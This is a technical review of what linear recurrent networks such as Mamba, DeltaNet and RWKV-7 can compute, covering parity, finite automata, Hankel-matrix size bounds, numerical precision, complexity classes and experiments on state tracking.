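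The linear recurrence was more useful in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which studies how a 48-layer Mamba model completes short texts about a group of friends. One text introduces Isaac, Lucas and Lauren and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", so the answer is "Lucas". Layer 39 was a bottleneck for moving the names between positions. Because that layer's update is linear in its state, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso guessed that it also stores the names linearly. They tested this by adding and subtracting average vectors for names, which made the model output a different name. However, they explained only part of the circuit and did not know why the layer first shifts each name one position forward.

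Neither Paulo and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba with a similar network whose recurrence was non-linear. Their results show that a linear recurrence doesn't prevent interpretation, but not that it makes interpretation easier.

### Recent work on recurrent states

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that intervening on small groups of directions inside Mamba improved its performance. A redesigned model performed even better, but the redesign changed several things, so it is unclear which change helped. *WriteSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the recurrent state itself.

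Most interpretability tools still come from work on transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, lists basic questions about models like Mamba that earlier transformer research had not addressed. These include how recurrent states store and update information, whether those states use superposition, and how to trace causes from one update to the next.

Linear recurrences also matter for interpreting models that still use softmax attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that, in hybrid language models, the linear layers help to build the query, which determines what the softmax attention layers look up. To explain why a softmax head attends to a particular word, researchers may therefore have to interpret the linear layers before it. The finding held for two kinds of linear layer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, but larger models built the query over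 several blocks.

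## What a purely linear cell can and cannot compute

A linear cell that is easy to analyse is useful only if it can do what a task requires. Only some kinds of linear cell can compute parity, the simple task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s.

### Parity

After a fixed-matrix cell, h' = Ah + Bx, has read two symbols, its state is a constant plus one term for each symbol. The same is true of any affine score f that a readout computes from the state, so

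f(00) + f(11) = f(01) + f(10),

because each side contains both symbols once in each position. To recognise parity with a threshold, the cell would have to put 00 and 11 on one side of it and 01 and 10 on the other, and then the two sums would differ. More fixed-matrix layers don't help, since the score stays affine.

The cell can count the 1s in its input, and a non-linear readout made of ReLUs can turn that count into parity by alternately rising and falling between successive whole numbers. But a readout of fixed size has a limited number of bends, so it fails beyond some count.

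An input-dependent linear cell can compute parity for inputs of any length using the single number described earlier, which it multiplies by −1 each time it reads a 1. A URN needs two numbers, because the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always a rotation, and a rotation cannot change the sign of a single number. With two, it can rotate the state by 180° at each 1. So parity requires a product of matrices that depend on the input, but no activation function.

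### Every finite automaton is a linear cell

In *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, Rabusseau, Li and Precup proved that input-dependent linear cells with n units compute the same functions of discrete symbols as weighted automata with n states, and that rearranging the parameters of one gives the other.

Weighted automata include ordinary finite automata, which move between a finite number of states and accept or reject a string according to where they end up. For example, an automaton that remembers whether the last symbol was an a needs two states. A linear cell can represent them as (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no":

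```
A(a) = ( 1  1 )       A(b) = ( 0  0 )
       ( 0  0 )              ( 1  1 )
```

Multiplying either state by A(a) gives (1, 0), and multiplying either by A(b) gives (0, 1). The same method works for any finite automaton, as *Quantum Automata and Quantum Grammars* notes. The cell's state vector has one entry for each of the automaton's states, and each column of a symbol's matrix has a single 1, which marks the automaton's next state. Linear cells can therefore recognise every regular language, meaning any set of strings that some finite automaton recognises.

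This construction can be very wasteful. An automaton that tracks five types of bracket nested up to ten deep needs a separate state for each possible list of open brackets, which comes to 12,207,031 states.

### Counting and nesting with exact arithmetic

If the numbers in the state can be as large or as precise as necessary, linear cells can go beyond regular languages. The crossing dependencies aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ are an example. Let p be the number of a's minus the number of c's, and let the state include 1, p and p²:

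```
reading a:    p becomes p + 1      p² becomes p² + 2p + 1
reading c:    p becomes p - 1      p² becomes p² - 2p + 1
```

Every new value is a weighted sum of the old values 1, p and p², so a matrix can perform the update, even though p² is not a linear function of p. The cell treats q, the number of b's minus the number of d's, in the same way. A small automaton inside the same state permanently changes a number w from 0 to 1 if the letters come in the wrong order. The score p² + q² + w is then 0 for strings in the language and at least 1 for all others.

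```
string      p     q     w     score
aabccd      0     0     0       0
aabcdd      1    -1     0       2
acbd        0     0     1       1
```

In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a weighted automaton can accept a string, by giving it the value zero or by giving it a positive value. Squaring makes either test work here, since the score is zero exactly when ½ minus the score is positive.

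The URNs and LSTMs that Bernardy and Lappin trained on this language made mistakes on strings only slightly longer than those in training. Their networks had to predict the next symbol rather than judge whole strings, but p and q would be enough for that too. During the c's, for instance, another c is possible as long as p is positive. The lack of activation functions therefore doesn't explain the mistakes, although a URN could not use this construction because its matrices are not orthogonal.

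A linear cell can store a whole string in one number. In Chen and colleagues' version, the cell multiplies the number by a fixed base and then adds a digit for each new letter. Their cell has a ReLU, but it has no effect because the number is never negative. The cell can also store the string in reverse in a second number, by adding each new digit multiplied by a growing power of the base. The two numbers are equal only if the string reads the same in both directions. If the cell also checks that a marker x occurs exactly once, it recognises strings like "abxba". Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that a finite automaton with added counters cannot recognise this language if it has to read one symbol per step.

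Rotations can store nested brackets. Suppose "(" rotates a three-dimensional state about the third axis by the angle whose cosine is 3/5, "[" rotates it about the first axis by the same angle, and each closing bracket reverses its opening bracket:

```
string      state
empty       ( 0,    1,     0   )
(           (-0.8,  0.6,   0   )
([          (-0.8,  0.36,  0.48)
([]         (-0.8,  0.6,   0   )
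([])        ( 0,    1,     0   )
```

These rotations generate a free group, which means that a product of them is the identity only if repeatedly deleting neighbouring rotations that undo each other removes the whole string. This is true because, after n rotations with nothing left to delete, some entry of the product matrix has denominator 5ⁿ in lowest terms, while the identity contains only whole numbers. Combinations of the two rotations provide independent rotations for any number of further bracket types.

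To check whether everything has cancelled, the cell can keep all nine entries of the product matrix in its state. The squared distance between this matrix and the identity is 6 minus twice the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is an affine function of the state. The trained URN's bracket matrices work in roughly the same way, since each closing bracket's matrix almost undoes the opening one's.

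### Cancellation works in both directions

A linear cell that cancels brackets like this cannot tell "()" from ")(". Let O be the matrix for an opening bracket and C the matrix for the closing one, and suppose that C undoes O from every state, so CO = I. Then O never sends two different states to the same state. A square matrix with this property also reaches every state, so any state h equals Og for some g. It follows that

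OCh = OCOg = Og = h.

The string ")(" therefore leaves every state unchanged, just as "()" does. The argument applies to every linear cell with a finite state, whether or not it uses orthogonal matrices or added vectors. Bernardy and Lappin's experiments could not reveal the problem because all their strings were correctly nested.

A single ReLU is enough to make the count depend on the order of the brackets. Suppose "(" adds 1 to a count h and ")" replaces h with ReLU(h − 1). If h starts at 0, "()" returns it to 0, but ")(" leaves it at 1, because the ReLU stops h from going below 0. A second ReLU unit can record that a closing bracket arrived when no bracket was open, which the network needs to reject strings such as ")()".

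A linear cell can still handle brackets up to a fixed depth if opening and closing brackets don't have to cancel exactly at the limits. In the bracket network of Foerster and colleagues, for example, an opening bracket followed by a closing one at the maximum depth of 5 leads to depth 4 instead of back to 5.

### Rotations cannot reset

The two-state cell that records whether the last symbol was an a works because A(a) maps both states to the same state. An orthogonal matrix preserves the distance between states, so a URN can't merge two states, and it can't solve the task by other means either.

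Suppose the state has two dimensions and b rotates it by 100°. Eighteen b's make five full turns, so the state after an a and eighteen b's is the same as after the a alone, and the network must give the same answer for both. With other angles and more dimensions, repeating b may never bring the state back exactly, but some number of repetitions will bring it as close as we like. To see why, divide the circle for each plane of rotation into N equal arcs. With r planes, there are Nʳ combinations of arcs, so two of the first Nʳ + 1 powers of b's matrix must fall in the same combination. If these are the i-th and j-th powers, with i < j, then j − i repetitions of b rotate every plane to within 360°/N of where it started.

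Suppose the URN's score for the string "a" is above the threshold, even slightly. We can append a number of b's that changes the score by less than that margin, so the network will accept a string that ends in b. If a score equal to the threshold also counts as acceptance, the same argument works starting from the string "b" and appending a's. The argument also covers any continuous non-linear readout.

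*Quantum Automata and Quantum Grammars* proves the general version: for any string w and any margin, there is a number of repetitions of w that can be inserted anywhere in any text while changing the output by less than the margin. The result also limits how far a URN can generalise on brackets. After "[" followed by a suitable number of "(", the state is almost the same as after "[" alone, so the network predicts "]" where only ")" is correct.

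That number can be very large. For a URN whose words each rotate only three planes, bringing every angle to within 10° takes at most 46,656 repetitions, but for 25 planes the bound is about 10³⁹, far more than any ordinary text repeats a word. A URN with enough dimensions can compute any function of strings up to a fixed length, because it can give every string its own coordinate and never has to merge two of them. For binary strings of up to 20 symbols, this takes about two million dimensions. The practical drawback of being unable to reset is therefore that old information takes up extra space.

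If a URN must keep a fixed gap between the scores of accepted and rejected strings, it can recognise a regular language only if every symbol permutes the states of the language's smallest automaton. Parity, counting modulo 3 and tracking shuffled objects all have this property, but *Quantum Automata and Quantum Grammars* notes that most regular languages do not. Without the gap requirement, a URN can recognise a few more languages. For example, if each a rotates the state by the angle whose cosine is 3/5 and b does nothing, the state ends exactly at its starting point only if the string contains no a. But strings with many a's can bring the state arbitrarily close to that point, so a small rounding error could change the answer.

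Some non-linear networks have the opposite weakness. In *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, Knorozova and Ronca (2024) studied networks of tanh units in which each unit receives the input and the outputs of earlier units, but not later ones. When each unit's weight on its own previous state is positive, these networks recognise exactly the star-free languages, the regular languages that involve no counting modulo a number. They can therefore remember the last symbol but cannot compute parity. Allowing these weights to be negative extends the range of languages the networks can recognise.

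Knorozova and Ronca build on a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes that a chain of two kinds of component can simulate any finite automaton. One kind stores a bit that the input can set or reset, and the other only permutes its states. A URN provides the permutations, and a tanh unit with a positive weight provides the resettable bit. An unrestricted linear cell can do both, but its reset matrix discards differences between states, so the gradient vanishes in those directions, as it must in any cell that forgets.

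### The size of the smallest cell

Even when a linear cell can compute a function, it may need an enormous state. The exact size comes from the function's Hankel matrix, a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, in which each entry is the function's value for the two joined together. For the function that counts the letter a, part of the table is:

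```
            ending:   empty    a    aa
beginning: empty        0      1     2
           a            1      2     3
           aa           2      3     4
```

The third row is twice the second minus the first. All the other rows of the full table are also combinations of the first two, so the table's rank, its number of independent rows, is 2. The smallest cell for counting a's therefore has two numbers in its state.

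The smallest linear cell that computes a function has as many numbers in its state as the rank of the function's Hankel matrix. A cell with n numbers computes each entry of this matrix as the inner product of two vectors of length n, one for the beginning of the input and one for the ending, so the rank is at most n. Conversely, factoring the Hankel matrix into such vectors, with length equal to its rank, gives the matrices of a cell of that size.

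Now suppose a network has to keep track of 20 switches. Each symbol turns one switch on or off, and the output must be 1 if all the switches are on at the end and 0 otherwise. With two switches, the relevant part of the Hankel matrix is:

```
                          the ending turns on
switches already on     none    1st    2nd    both
none                      0      0      0      1
1st                       0      0      1      1
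2nd                       0      1      0      1
both                      1      1      1      1
```

No row is a linear combination of the others, so the rank is 4. The same pattern holds for any number of switches, so 20 switches require 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, dimensions. A linear cell can therefore be no smaller than a finite automaton with a separate state for every combination of switch settings.

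If the readout has a threshold, 21 dimensions are enough. The state can hold a constant 1 and one number for each of the 20 switches, and setting a switch's number to 1 or 0 is a linear operation on this state. All the switches are on exactly when the 20 numbers add up to more than 19½. Without the threshold, the linear cell needs over a million dimensions because it must compute an exact "all on" signal, which is the product of the 20 numbers. Storing the switches doesn't require the extra dimensions.

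A threshold on a linear score isn't always enough. A theorem that Jürgen Forster published in 2002 implies that a linear cell with this readout needs at least 1,024 dimensions to tell whether an even number of switches are on. A readout with a few layers of ReLUs can tell from the same 21 numbers. But no readout can help if the network needs the answer in the middle of a string, to decide how to treat later symbols. The cell then has to hold the answer in its state, and the Hankel matrix again determines how many dimensions it needs.

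The Hankel matrix can also be used to train linear cells without gradient descent. Rabusseau and colleagues estimate a finite block of it from data, factor the block and read off the cell's matrices. If a linear cell generated the data, the method provably recovers an equivalent cell as the amount of data grows. In simulations, gradient descent could improve the result considerably. Li and colleagues found a much faster version for large Hankel matrices already factored as tensor trains. These recovery guarantees are an advantage over LSTMs, but they don't cover a URN trained by gradient descent.

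### How precision changes the comparison

Some researchers prove that non-linear recurrent networks can simulate any computer, and others that they are no more powerful than finite automata. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, by Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, explains that both results are right because they make different assumptions about arithmetic. A fair comparison between non-linear and linear cells therefore has to use the same kind of numbers for both.

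With unlimited precision, the non-linear cell can compute far more than the linear one. Siegelmann and Sontag's 886-unit construction stores a stack of bits in a single number g. Pushing a 0 replaces g with g/4 + 1/4, and pushing a 1 replaces it with g/4 + 3/4. Both operations are affine, and so are their inverses, 4g − 1 and 4g − 3. But the correct inverse for removing a bit depends on whether that bit is 0 or 1. ReLUs can compute the top bit as ReLU(4g − 2) − ReLU(4g − 3). A linear cell can use its stack only if the input specifies the top bit, as a closing bracket does when the bits encode bracket types.

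This construction is unrealistic in two ways. It reads the whole input and then computes the answer with no limit on the number of steps, whereas a language model must make a prediction after each token. Also, according to Weiss and colleagues, a 32-bit number can store only about 15 zeros on the stack. The first objection is not decisive, because Merrill and colleagues proved that a cell can simulate a machine with several stacks while reading its input if its update is a small ReLU network and its precision can grow with the length of the text. They also proved that linear networks cannot match this unless a widely held conjecture about parallel computation is false.

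If the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, there is still enough precision to count symbols. Merrill and colleagues showed that a non-linear cell can then simulate a finite automaton with counters. The linear cell for aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ also works at this precision, because p² and q² never exceed the square of the length. The bracket rotations do not work, because they need about 2.3 more bits for every level of nesting. Unlike the linear cell, the non-linear cell can check partway through a string whether a counter is zero and change its behaviour accordingly.

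Weiss and colleagues compared how well different non-linear cells count. An LSTM counts by holding its forget and input gates at 1 and setting its candidate to 1 or −1, which raises or lowers the cell state by one. While it does this, the cell state follows a linear rule. The states of a GRU and a simple tanh network stay between −1 and 1, so neither can count without limit unless it has unlimited precision. A ReLU network can count without limit if it uses one unit to count up and another to count down.

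They trained small LSTMs and GRUs, with 10 units each, on two counting languages. For aⁿbⁿ, with n up to 100 in training, the LSTM was reliable up to n = 256, while the GRU accepted strings with one extra b from n = 39. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, with n up to 50 in training, the LSTM was reliable up to n = 100, while the GRU wrongly accepted a string with 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's. The LSTM classified 100% of random test strings correctly for aⁿbⁿ and 98.6% for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, compared with 87.0% and 86.9% for the GRU. The LSTM failed on longer strings because its gates were not quite at their limits. It might, for example, add 0.99 for each a and subtract 0.98 for each b. A trained linear cell would drift in the same way if its matrices were slightly off.

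Weiss and colleagues describe their networks as having finite precision. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) gives 2²⁴ again, so both an LSTM and a linear cell would stop counting there.

If a recurrent network's state has a fixed number of bits, the network is a finite automaton and can recognise only regular languages. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, proved that simple ReLU networks can recognise every regular language. Input-dependent linear cells can too, and the matrices they use to simulate a finite automaton contain only 0s and 1s, so they cause no rounding errors.

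| Bits per number | ReLU cell | Input-dependent linear cell |
|---|---|---|
| Grow with the length of the text | Can simulate machines with several stacks | Can store the whole text, but cannot act on what it has stored |
| Grow with the logarithm of the length | Can count, and can act on a count at any point | Can count, and can compare counts at the readout |
| Fixed | All regular languages | All regular languages |

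On real hardware, then, activation functions in the cell do not let it recognise more languages, but they can greatly reduce the size of the state, as in the example of the switches.

The last row of the table assumes that the linear cell can use any matrix. Nowak and colleagues analysed networks with diagonal matrices. If the numbers on the diagonal are never negative and the arithmetic is floating-point, each update preserves the order of the possible values. Repeating a symbol then moves a number in one direction until it stops, so it can't track parity by alternating between "even" and "odd". Allowing −1 on the diagonal makes parity possible, but not counting modulo 3. A full matrix can count modulo 3 by cycling through three entries. With integers that wrap around (255 + 1 = 0 in eight bits), adding 1 at each step is enough for parity, even with no negative numbers on the diagonal.

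The details of the arithmetic can even make a linear cell non-linear. Some hardware handles overflow by clamping, which means replacing any number outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If the range is from −100 to 100, subtracting 100 and then adding it back has this effect:

```
start      after subtracting 100      after adding 100
 30                -70                       30
-30               -100 (clamped)              0
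```

This is a ReLU, although the formula contains only additions. Nowak and colleagues use this trick to show that a clamped cell with an affine formula can simulate any finite automaton.

Rounding also affects the property that Bernardy and Lappin use to argue for the URN. Matrix multiplication is not exactly associative in floating-point arithmetic, so multiplying the state by a phrase's matrix can give a slightly different result from multiplying it by each word's matrix in turn. Orthogonal matrices neither increase nor reduce these errors at later steps, whereas a saturated tanh unit reduces small errors in its state at every step.

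## Linear recurrences with non-linear layers between them

A purely linear cell can count symbols or remember switch settings, but only the readout can use that information non-linearly. Deep linear RNNs in effect put a non-linear readout, usually a feedforward network, after every recurrence, so the next recurrence can use a comparison or product that the previous one could not compute.

The designs differ mainly in the matrix that multiplies the state at each step.

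| Design | Matrix that multiplies the state |
|---|---|
| S4 | The same matrix at every step |
| Linear attention | The identity, so nothing fades |
| Mamba | A diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, which depend on the input |
| DeltaNet | I − βkkᵀ, where the vector k and the number β depend on the input |
| RWKV-7 | A diagonal matrix minus a column times a row, all of which depend on the input |

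Linear attention is attention without the softmax. Each token has a key k, a value v and a query q, and in the simplest version a token's output is the sum of (q·k)v over all the keys and values so far. Since q is the same in every term, the sum equals qᵀH, where H is the sum of the matrices kvᵀ. The network can keep H as its state and add one kvᵀ per token, instead of storing every earlier token.

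Linear attention never removes anything from its state H. If a key of length 1 arrives first with the value 5 and later with the value 2, a query equal to that key returns 7. DeltaNet updates its state by H' = (I − βkkᵀ)H + βkvᵀ, which removes a fraction β of what the state holds under the key and adds the same fraction of the new value. If the state holds 5 under the key when the second token arrives, the query returns 2 with β = 1 and 3.5 with β = ½.

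### The parallel scan

Every step in these recurrences has the form h → Ah + b, and so does any run of steps. Doing A₁h + b₁ and then A₂h + b₂ gives A₂A₁h + (A₂b₁ + b₂). Because this way of combining steps is associative, a computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on:

```
four steps        2h + 1      3h        -h + 2      h + 4
first round            6h + 3                -h + 6
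second round                     -6h + 3
```

Starting from h = 1, the four steps give 3, 9, −7 and −3, and the combined formula also gives −3. Each round halves the number of pieces, so computing the final state for 1,024 tokens takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. A variant called a parallel scan also produces all the intermediate states.

The scan multiplies matrices together, which takes a lot of computation if they are large and dense. Diagonal matrices take much less. Restricting a fixed-matrix cell like S4's to diagonal matrices also loses almost no expressive power, because nearly every matrix becomes diagonal in suitable coordinates if we allow complex numbers. But when the matrix changes with each word, one set of coordinates generally cannot make them all diagonal. Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, which is a limitation for tasks such as tracking shuffled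 objects, where the order of the moves matters. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 compromise by using non-diagonal matrices that can each be described by a few vectors.

### Universal for a fixed length

Orvieto, De and colleagues (2023), in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections*, proved that a single linear recurrence followed by an MLP can approximate any sufficiently smooth function from input sequences to output sequences, even if the recurrence uses a fixed diagonal matrix. In the theorem, the network's size can depend on the sequence length, so the result does not contradict the proofs that many such networks cannot track a changing situation.

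In the proof, the recurrence only stores the inputs, and the MLP does the rest of the computation. Suppose one unit adds each input to its old value, while another halves its old value before adding the input. After two inputs u₁ and u₂, the state is (u₁ + u₂, u₁/2 + u₂). Doubling the difference between the two entries gives u₁, and subtracting u₁ from the first entry gives u₂. Two units cannot store three inputs this way, because different sequences can produce the same state. For example, the sequences 2, −3, 1 and 0, 0, 0 both leave the state at (0, 0).

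For sequences of L inputs with M numbers each, the recurrence may need L × M units. The bound on the MLP's width also grows in proportion to L, because the MLP may have to compute a different function at each position. An extra unit that adds 1 at every step supplies the position. State tracking requires one network of fixed size that works at every length, which the theorem does not guarantee. An earlier claim that linear state-space models can simulate any recurrent network similarly relied on an infinite number of layers, according to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*.

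The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. If the diagonal entries are real numbers, recovering the inputs can magnify small errors in the state by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of units. Complex entries spaced evenly around the unit circle avoid this. Orvieto and colleagues showed how the entries' magnitudes affect recovery, using a random recurrence that read images of digits one pixel at a time. They could recover only the most recent pixels from the final state when the magnitudes ranged from 0 to 1, but they could recover the whole image when the magnitudes ranged from 0.99 to 1.

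Multiplying by a complex number of size 1 is a rotation, so a unitary recurrence stores its inputs best. But in the trained networks that performed best, the recurrences were not unitary and some parts of the state faded, which counts against the idea that a network should retain all its inputs.

### Multiplication inside the recurrence

In an input-dependent linear cell, the state is a product of matrices that depend on the inputs. Lizaire and colleagues proved that a single cell of this kind can compute some functions that no fixed-size stack of fixed-matrix cells can, even with activation functions between the layers. This holds if the inputs can be any vectors and the sequence can be any length.

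The state of a fixed-matrix layer is a weighted sum of the inputs it has received so far, so the layer cannot multiply a new matrix into a running product. It could store all the inputs for the next activation function to multiply, but a fixed-size state can hold only so many. Nor can it rely on the layer below to supply the running product, because that layer has the same limitation, and the bottom layer has no layer below it to compute the product.

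The theorem applies to recurrences like S4's but not to Mamba or DeltaNet, whose matrices depend on the input. Lizaire and colleagues write that the theorem holds for "arbitrarily complex nonlinearities", but their proof requires continuous, invertible activation functions. Cosine is not invertible, and with exact arithmetic it makes parity easy to compute. A fixed-matrix cell can count the 1s, and cos(πn) is 1 when the count n is even and −1 when it is odd.

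They also trained networks to compute parity on sequences of 20 symbols. With tanh only between the layers, networks with one or two layers failed, while those with four or eight came close to zero error once they had more than 50 units per layer. With tanh inside the recurrence, one layer with fewer than 20 units was enough. The deeper networks' success does not contradict the theorem, because the sequence length was fixed.

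### Five classes of problems

Complexity theory gives a more general way to compare these networks. It sorts problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with input length. The table lists five classes, each containing the ones above it. For the circuits in the first three rows, the number of gates may grow polynomially with input length.

| Class | What is enough to solve its problems | Networks |
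|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | A circuit with a fixed number of layers, whose gates can check whether at least k of their inputs are on | Transformers, S4, Mamba |
| NC¹ | A circuit of gates with at most two inputs, whose number of layers grows as the logarithm of the length | Permutation-diagonal linear RNNs |
| PNC¹ | A circuit of the same depth that adds and multiplies whole numbers, then checks whether the result is positive | DeltaNet, RWKV-7 |
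| L | A computer whose working memory grows as the logarithm of the length | Non-linear cells with logarithmic precision |
| P | A computer whose running time grows as a polynomial in the length | Non-linear cells with polynomial precision |

The last four placements, from Merrill and colleagues, are tight, meaning that each network stays within its class and can also solve a "complete" problem, one as hard as any in the class. For the first row, we know only that the networks stay within the class. A permutation-diagonal network uses matrices that only move and rescale the entries of the state.

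*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* shows why S4 and Mamba are in TC⁰. The state is a sum in which each input is multiplied by all the later matrices. For S4, each of these products is a power of one matrix. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so each product reduces to a separate product of numbers for each diagonal entry. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute both kinds of product with precision logarithmic in the sequence length. They can also compute the sum and the non-linear layers, so a circuit of fixed depth can compute a model with a fixed number of layers.

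David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking shuffles of five objects is complete for NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most researchers believe, then no S4, Mamba or transformer model of fixed size can track these shuffles for sequences of every length. The same limit applies to following a chess game when only the starting and finishing squares of each move are given. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proves this by turning shuffles into chess moves. Swapping a rook and a queen, for example, takes twelve moves, and in six of them a white piece steps back and forth while Black rearranges the board.

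In the paper's experiments, networks had to give the result of a sequence of shuffles after each step. Single-layer non-linear networks learned this at every length tested, and so did a single-layer variant of S4 whose matrix depended fully on the input. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. However, they also needed more layers for a simpler task in which order matters, even though it is in TC⁰. Either these networks cannot express everything in TC⁰ or training did not find the solution, so their failure on shuffles of five objects is not clear evidence for the theorem.

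### Negative eigenvalues

Some limits don't depend on any conjecture. As the previous section explained, diagonal matrices with no negative entries cannot track parity in floating-point arithmetic. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to non-diagonal matrices, such as DeltaNet's. Suppose a finite-precision network reads a long string of 1s, so that its first layer applies the same matrix repeatedly. If that matrix has no negative or complex eigenvalues, the layer's state eventually stops changing. The next layer then receives a constant input, so its state eventually stops changing too. The network's output therefore becomes constant, although the correct answer alternates between odd and even with each new 1.

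In DeltaNet, k has length 1 and β originally lay between 0 and 1. The matrix I − βkkᵀ multiplies the direction k by 1 − β and leaves all perpendicular directions alone, so its eigenvalues were never negative. Grazzi and colleagues doubled the range of β, which requires no extra computation. For k = (1, −1)/√2, this is the effect on the state (1, 0):

```
               β = 0.5               β = 1               β = 2
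I - βkkᵀ    ( 0.75  0.25 )       ( 0.5  0.5 )          ( 0  1 )
            ( 0.25  0.75 )       ( 0.5  0.5 )          ( 1  0 )

new state   (0.75, 0.25)         (0.5, 0.5)            (0, 1)
```

At β = 2 the matrix is a reflection. Here k points along the difference between the two entries, so the reflection reverses that difference and swaps them. Values of β up to 1 can only bring the entries closer together, which loses the distinction between the original state and the swapped one.

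Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on up to 256. The table gives accuracy for the best of three runs, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The sLSTM is a non-linear successor to the LSTM.

| Network | Parity | Arithmetic modulo a fixed number |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, original range | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, range extended to −1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
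| DeltaNet, original range | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, range extended to −1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| sLSTM | 1.000 | 0.787 |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |

One reflection per token is enough to swap two objects, but cycling the positions of three objects takes two. This limit showed in tests that required tracking five objects. When the inputs were only swaps, DeltaNet with the extended range learned the task with one layer, while the original version with five layers barely worked beyond the training length. When any shuffle of the five objects was allowed, every model failed before sequences reached 30 shuffles. Spreading each shuffle over four tokens gave a five-layer DeltaNet enough reflections, and it worked up to about 200 tokens, or 50 shuffles.

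Grazzi and colleagues proved that linear RNNs with several of these matrices per token can recognise every regular language. Their construction may need 2ⁿ layers for an automaton with n states, although they suspect that far fewer would be enough. An unrestricted input-dependent cell needs only one layer, so most of this depth comes from restricting the matrices to ones that need little computation.

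### Multiplying matrices with DeltaNet

The complete problem for PNC¹ is to multiply a list of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and decide whether the top-left entry of the product is positive. A cell with unrestricted matrices could keep the nine entries of the running product in its state and update them directly, but DeltaNet has to build each multiplication from steps of the form I − βkkᵀ.

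Merrill and colleagues proved that four layers can do this. The input supplies the matrices one entry at a time. The first three layers collect a block of 78 matrices, which takes 702 tokens, and look up how to break their product into 694 steps that DeltaNet can perform. The fourth layer carries out these steps while the next block is arriving. The lookup depends on the last 1,404 tokens, each of which has three possible values, so it must cover about 10⁶⁷⁰ cases. The network has a fixed size, as the theorem requires, but it is far too large to build. A DeltaNet of practical size may need a quite different solution.

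PNC¹ is an upper bound on the expressive power of every linear RNN, whatever form its matrices take. A linear RNN's state is a sum of matrix products, and grouping the multiplications as in a parallel scan gives a circuit of logarithmic depth that only adds and multiplies. The non-linear layers can also be computed in PNC¹.

This also shows how much speed a designer gives up for expressive power. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm of the length is about 16 to 20. At these lengths, the best known circuits of ordinary logic gates for PNC¹ are about three times deeper than those for NC¹. For a non-linear cell with logarithmic precision, the best known depth grows as the square of the logarithm, which is 256 to 400. Newer methods can run some non-linear cells in parallel by repeatedly approximating them with linear ones. The running time of these methods also grows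 as the square of the logarithm when the cell behaves predictably.

### Following a path

To separate non-linear cells from linear ones, Merrill and colleagues used a problem about paths. The nodes of a graph are numbered, each node has at most one outgoing edge, and every edge leads to a higher number. The edges arrive in order, and the network must decide whether a path leads from a given start to a given target. It only has to remember the node it has reached so far:

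```
start at 1      edge 1→3      edge 2→5      edge 3→4      target 4?
reached: 1          3             3             4            yes
```

At each edge, the network compares the node it has reached with the node where the edge begins, and moves along the edge only if they are the same. A non-linear cell can make this comparison using counters in its state and only logarithmic precision. The problem is complete for L, so if L is larger than PNC¹, no linear RNN can solve it for graphs of every size.

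For a single linear layer, Merrill and colleagues give a proof that doesn't rely on a conjecture. In a graph with no edges, the answer is yes only if the start and the target are the same node. The corresponding Hankel matrix has a 1 for each matching pair and 0 everywhere else, so its rank grows without limit. But this rules out only a linear cell that outputs exactly 1 or 0. A linear cell with a threshold at its readout can handle graphs with no edges by computing the squared difference between the two node numbers, as in the earlier example with crossing dependencies.

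### Tests on graphs and matrix products

Merrill and colleagues trained two-layer networks on graphs and lists of matrices of sizes 1 to 100, and tested them on sizes up to 300. Every network did well on graphs of the training sizes. Only the non-linear recurrent network stayed almost perfect on larger graphs, while the transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 got much worse. Merrill and colleagues think this confirms the theory.

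However, the test graphs were much easier than the general problem. Each consisted of two separate paths that together covered all the nodes, and the task was to decide whether the first and last nodes were on the same path. We can do this by going through the nodes in order and counting the switches from one path to the other. The first and last nodes are on the same path exactly when this count is even. A switch happens whenever a node's edge skips the next node or the node has no edge. The task therefore requires only simple comparisons followed by parity, which puts it in TC⁰. So the linear RNNs' failure on larger graphs cannot come from a gap between PNC¹ and L. It may have more to do with the difficulty of tracking parity without negative eigenvalues, or with the solution that training happened to reach.

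The matrix tests agree better with the theory. In the modular version, the networks had to output an entry of the running product modulo a fixed prime. In the zero test, they had to decide whether the top-left entry of the full product was zero. The non-linear network, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 were almost perfect at the training lengths in both versions. On longer lists, they lost some accuracy in the modular version but very little in the zero test. The transformer and Mamba did poorly on the modular version at every length. These results support a difference between diagonal matrices and less restricted ones, but the modular version has only finitely many possible products, so it tests NC¹ rather than PNC¹. Mamba improved on the zero test as the lists got longer, which suggests that longer lists contained some shortcut.

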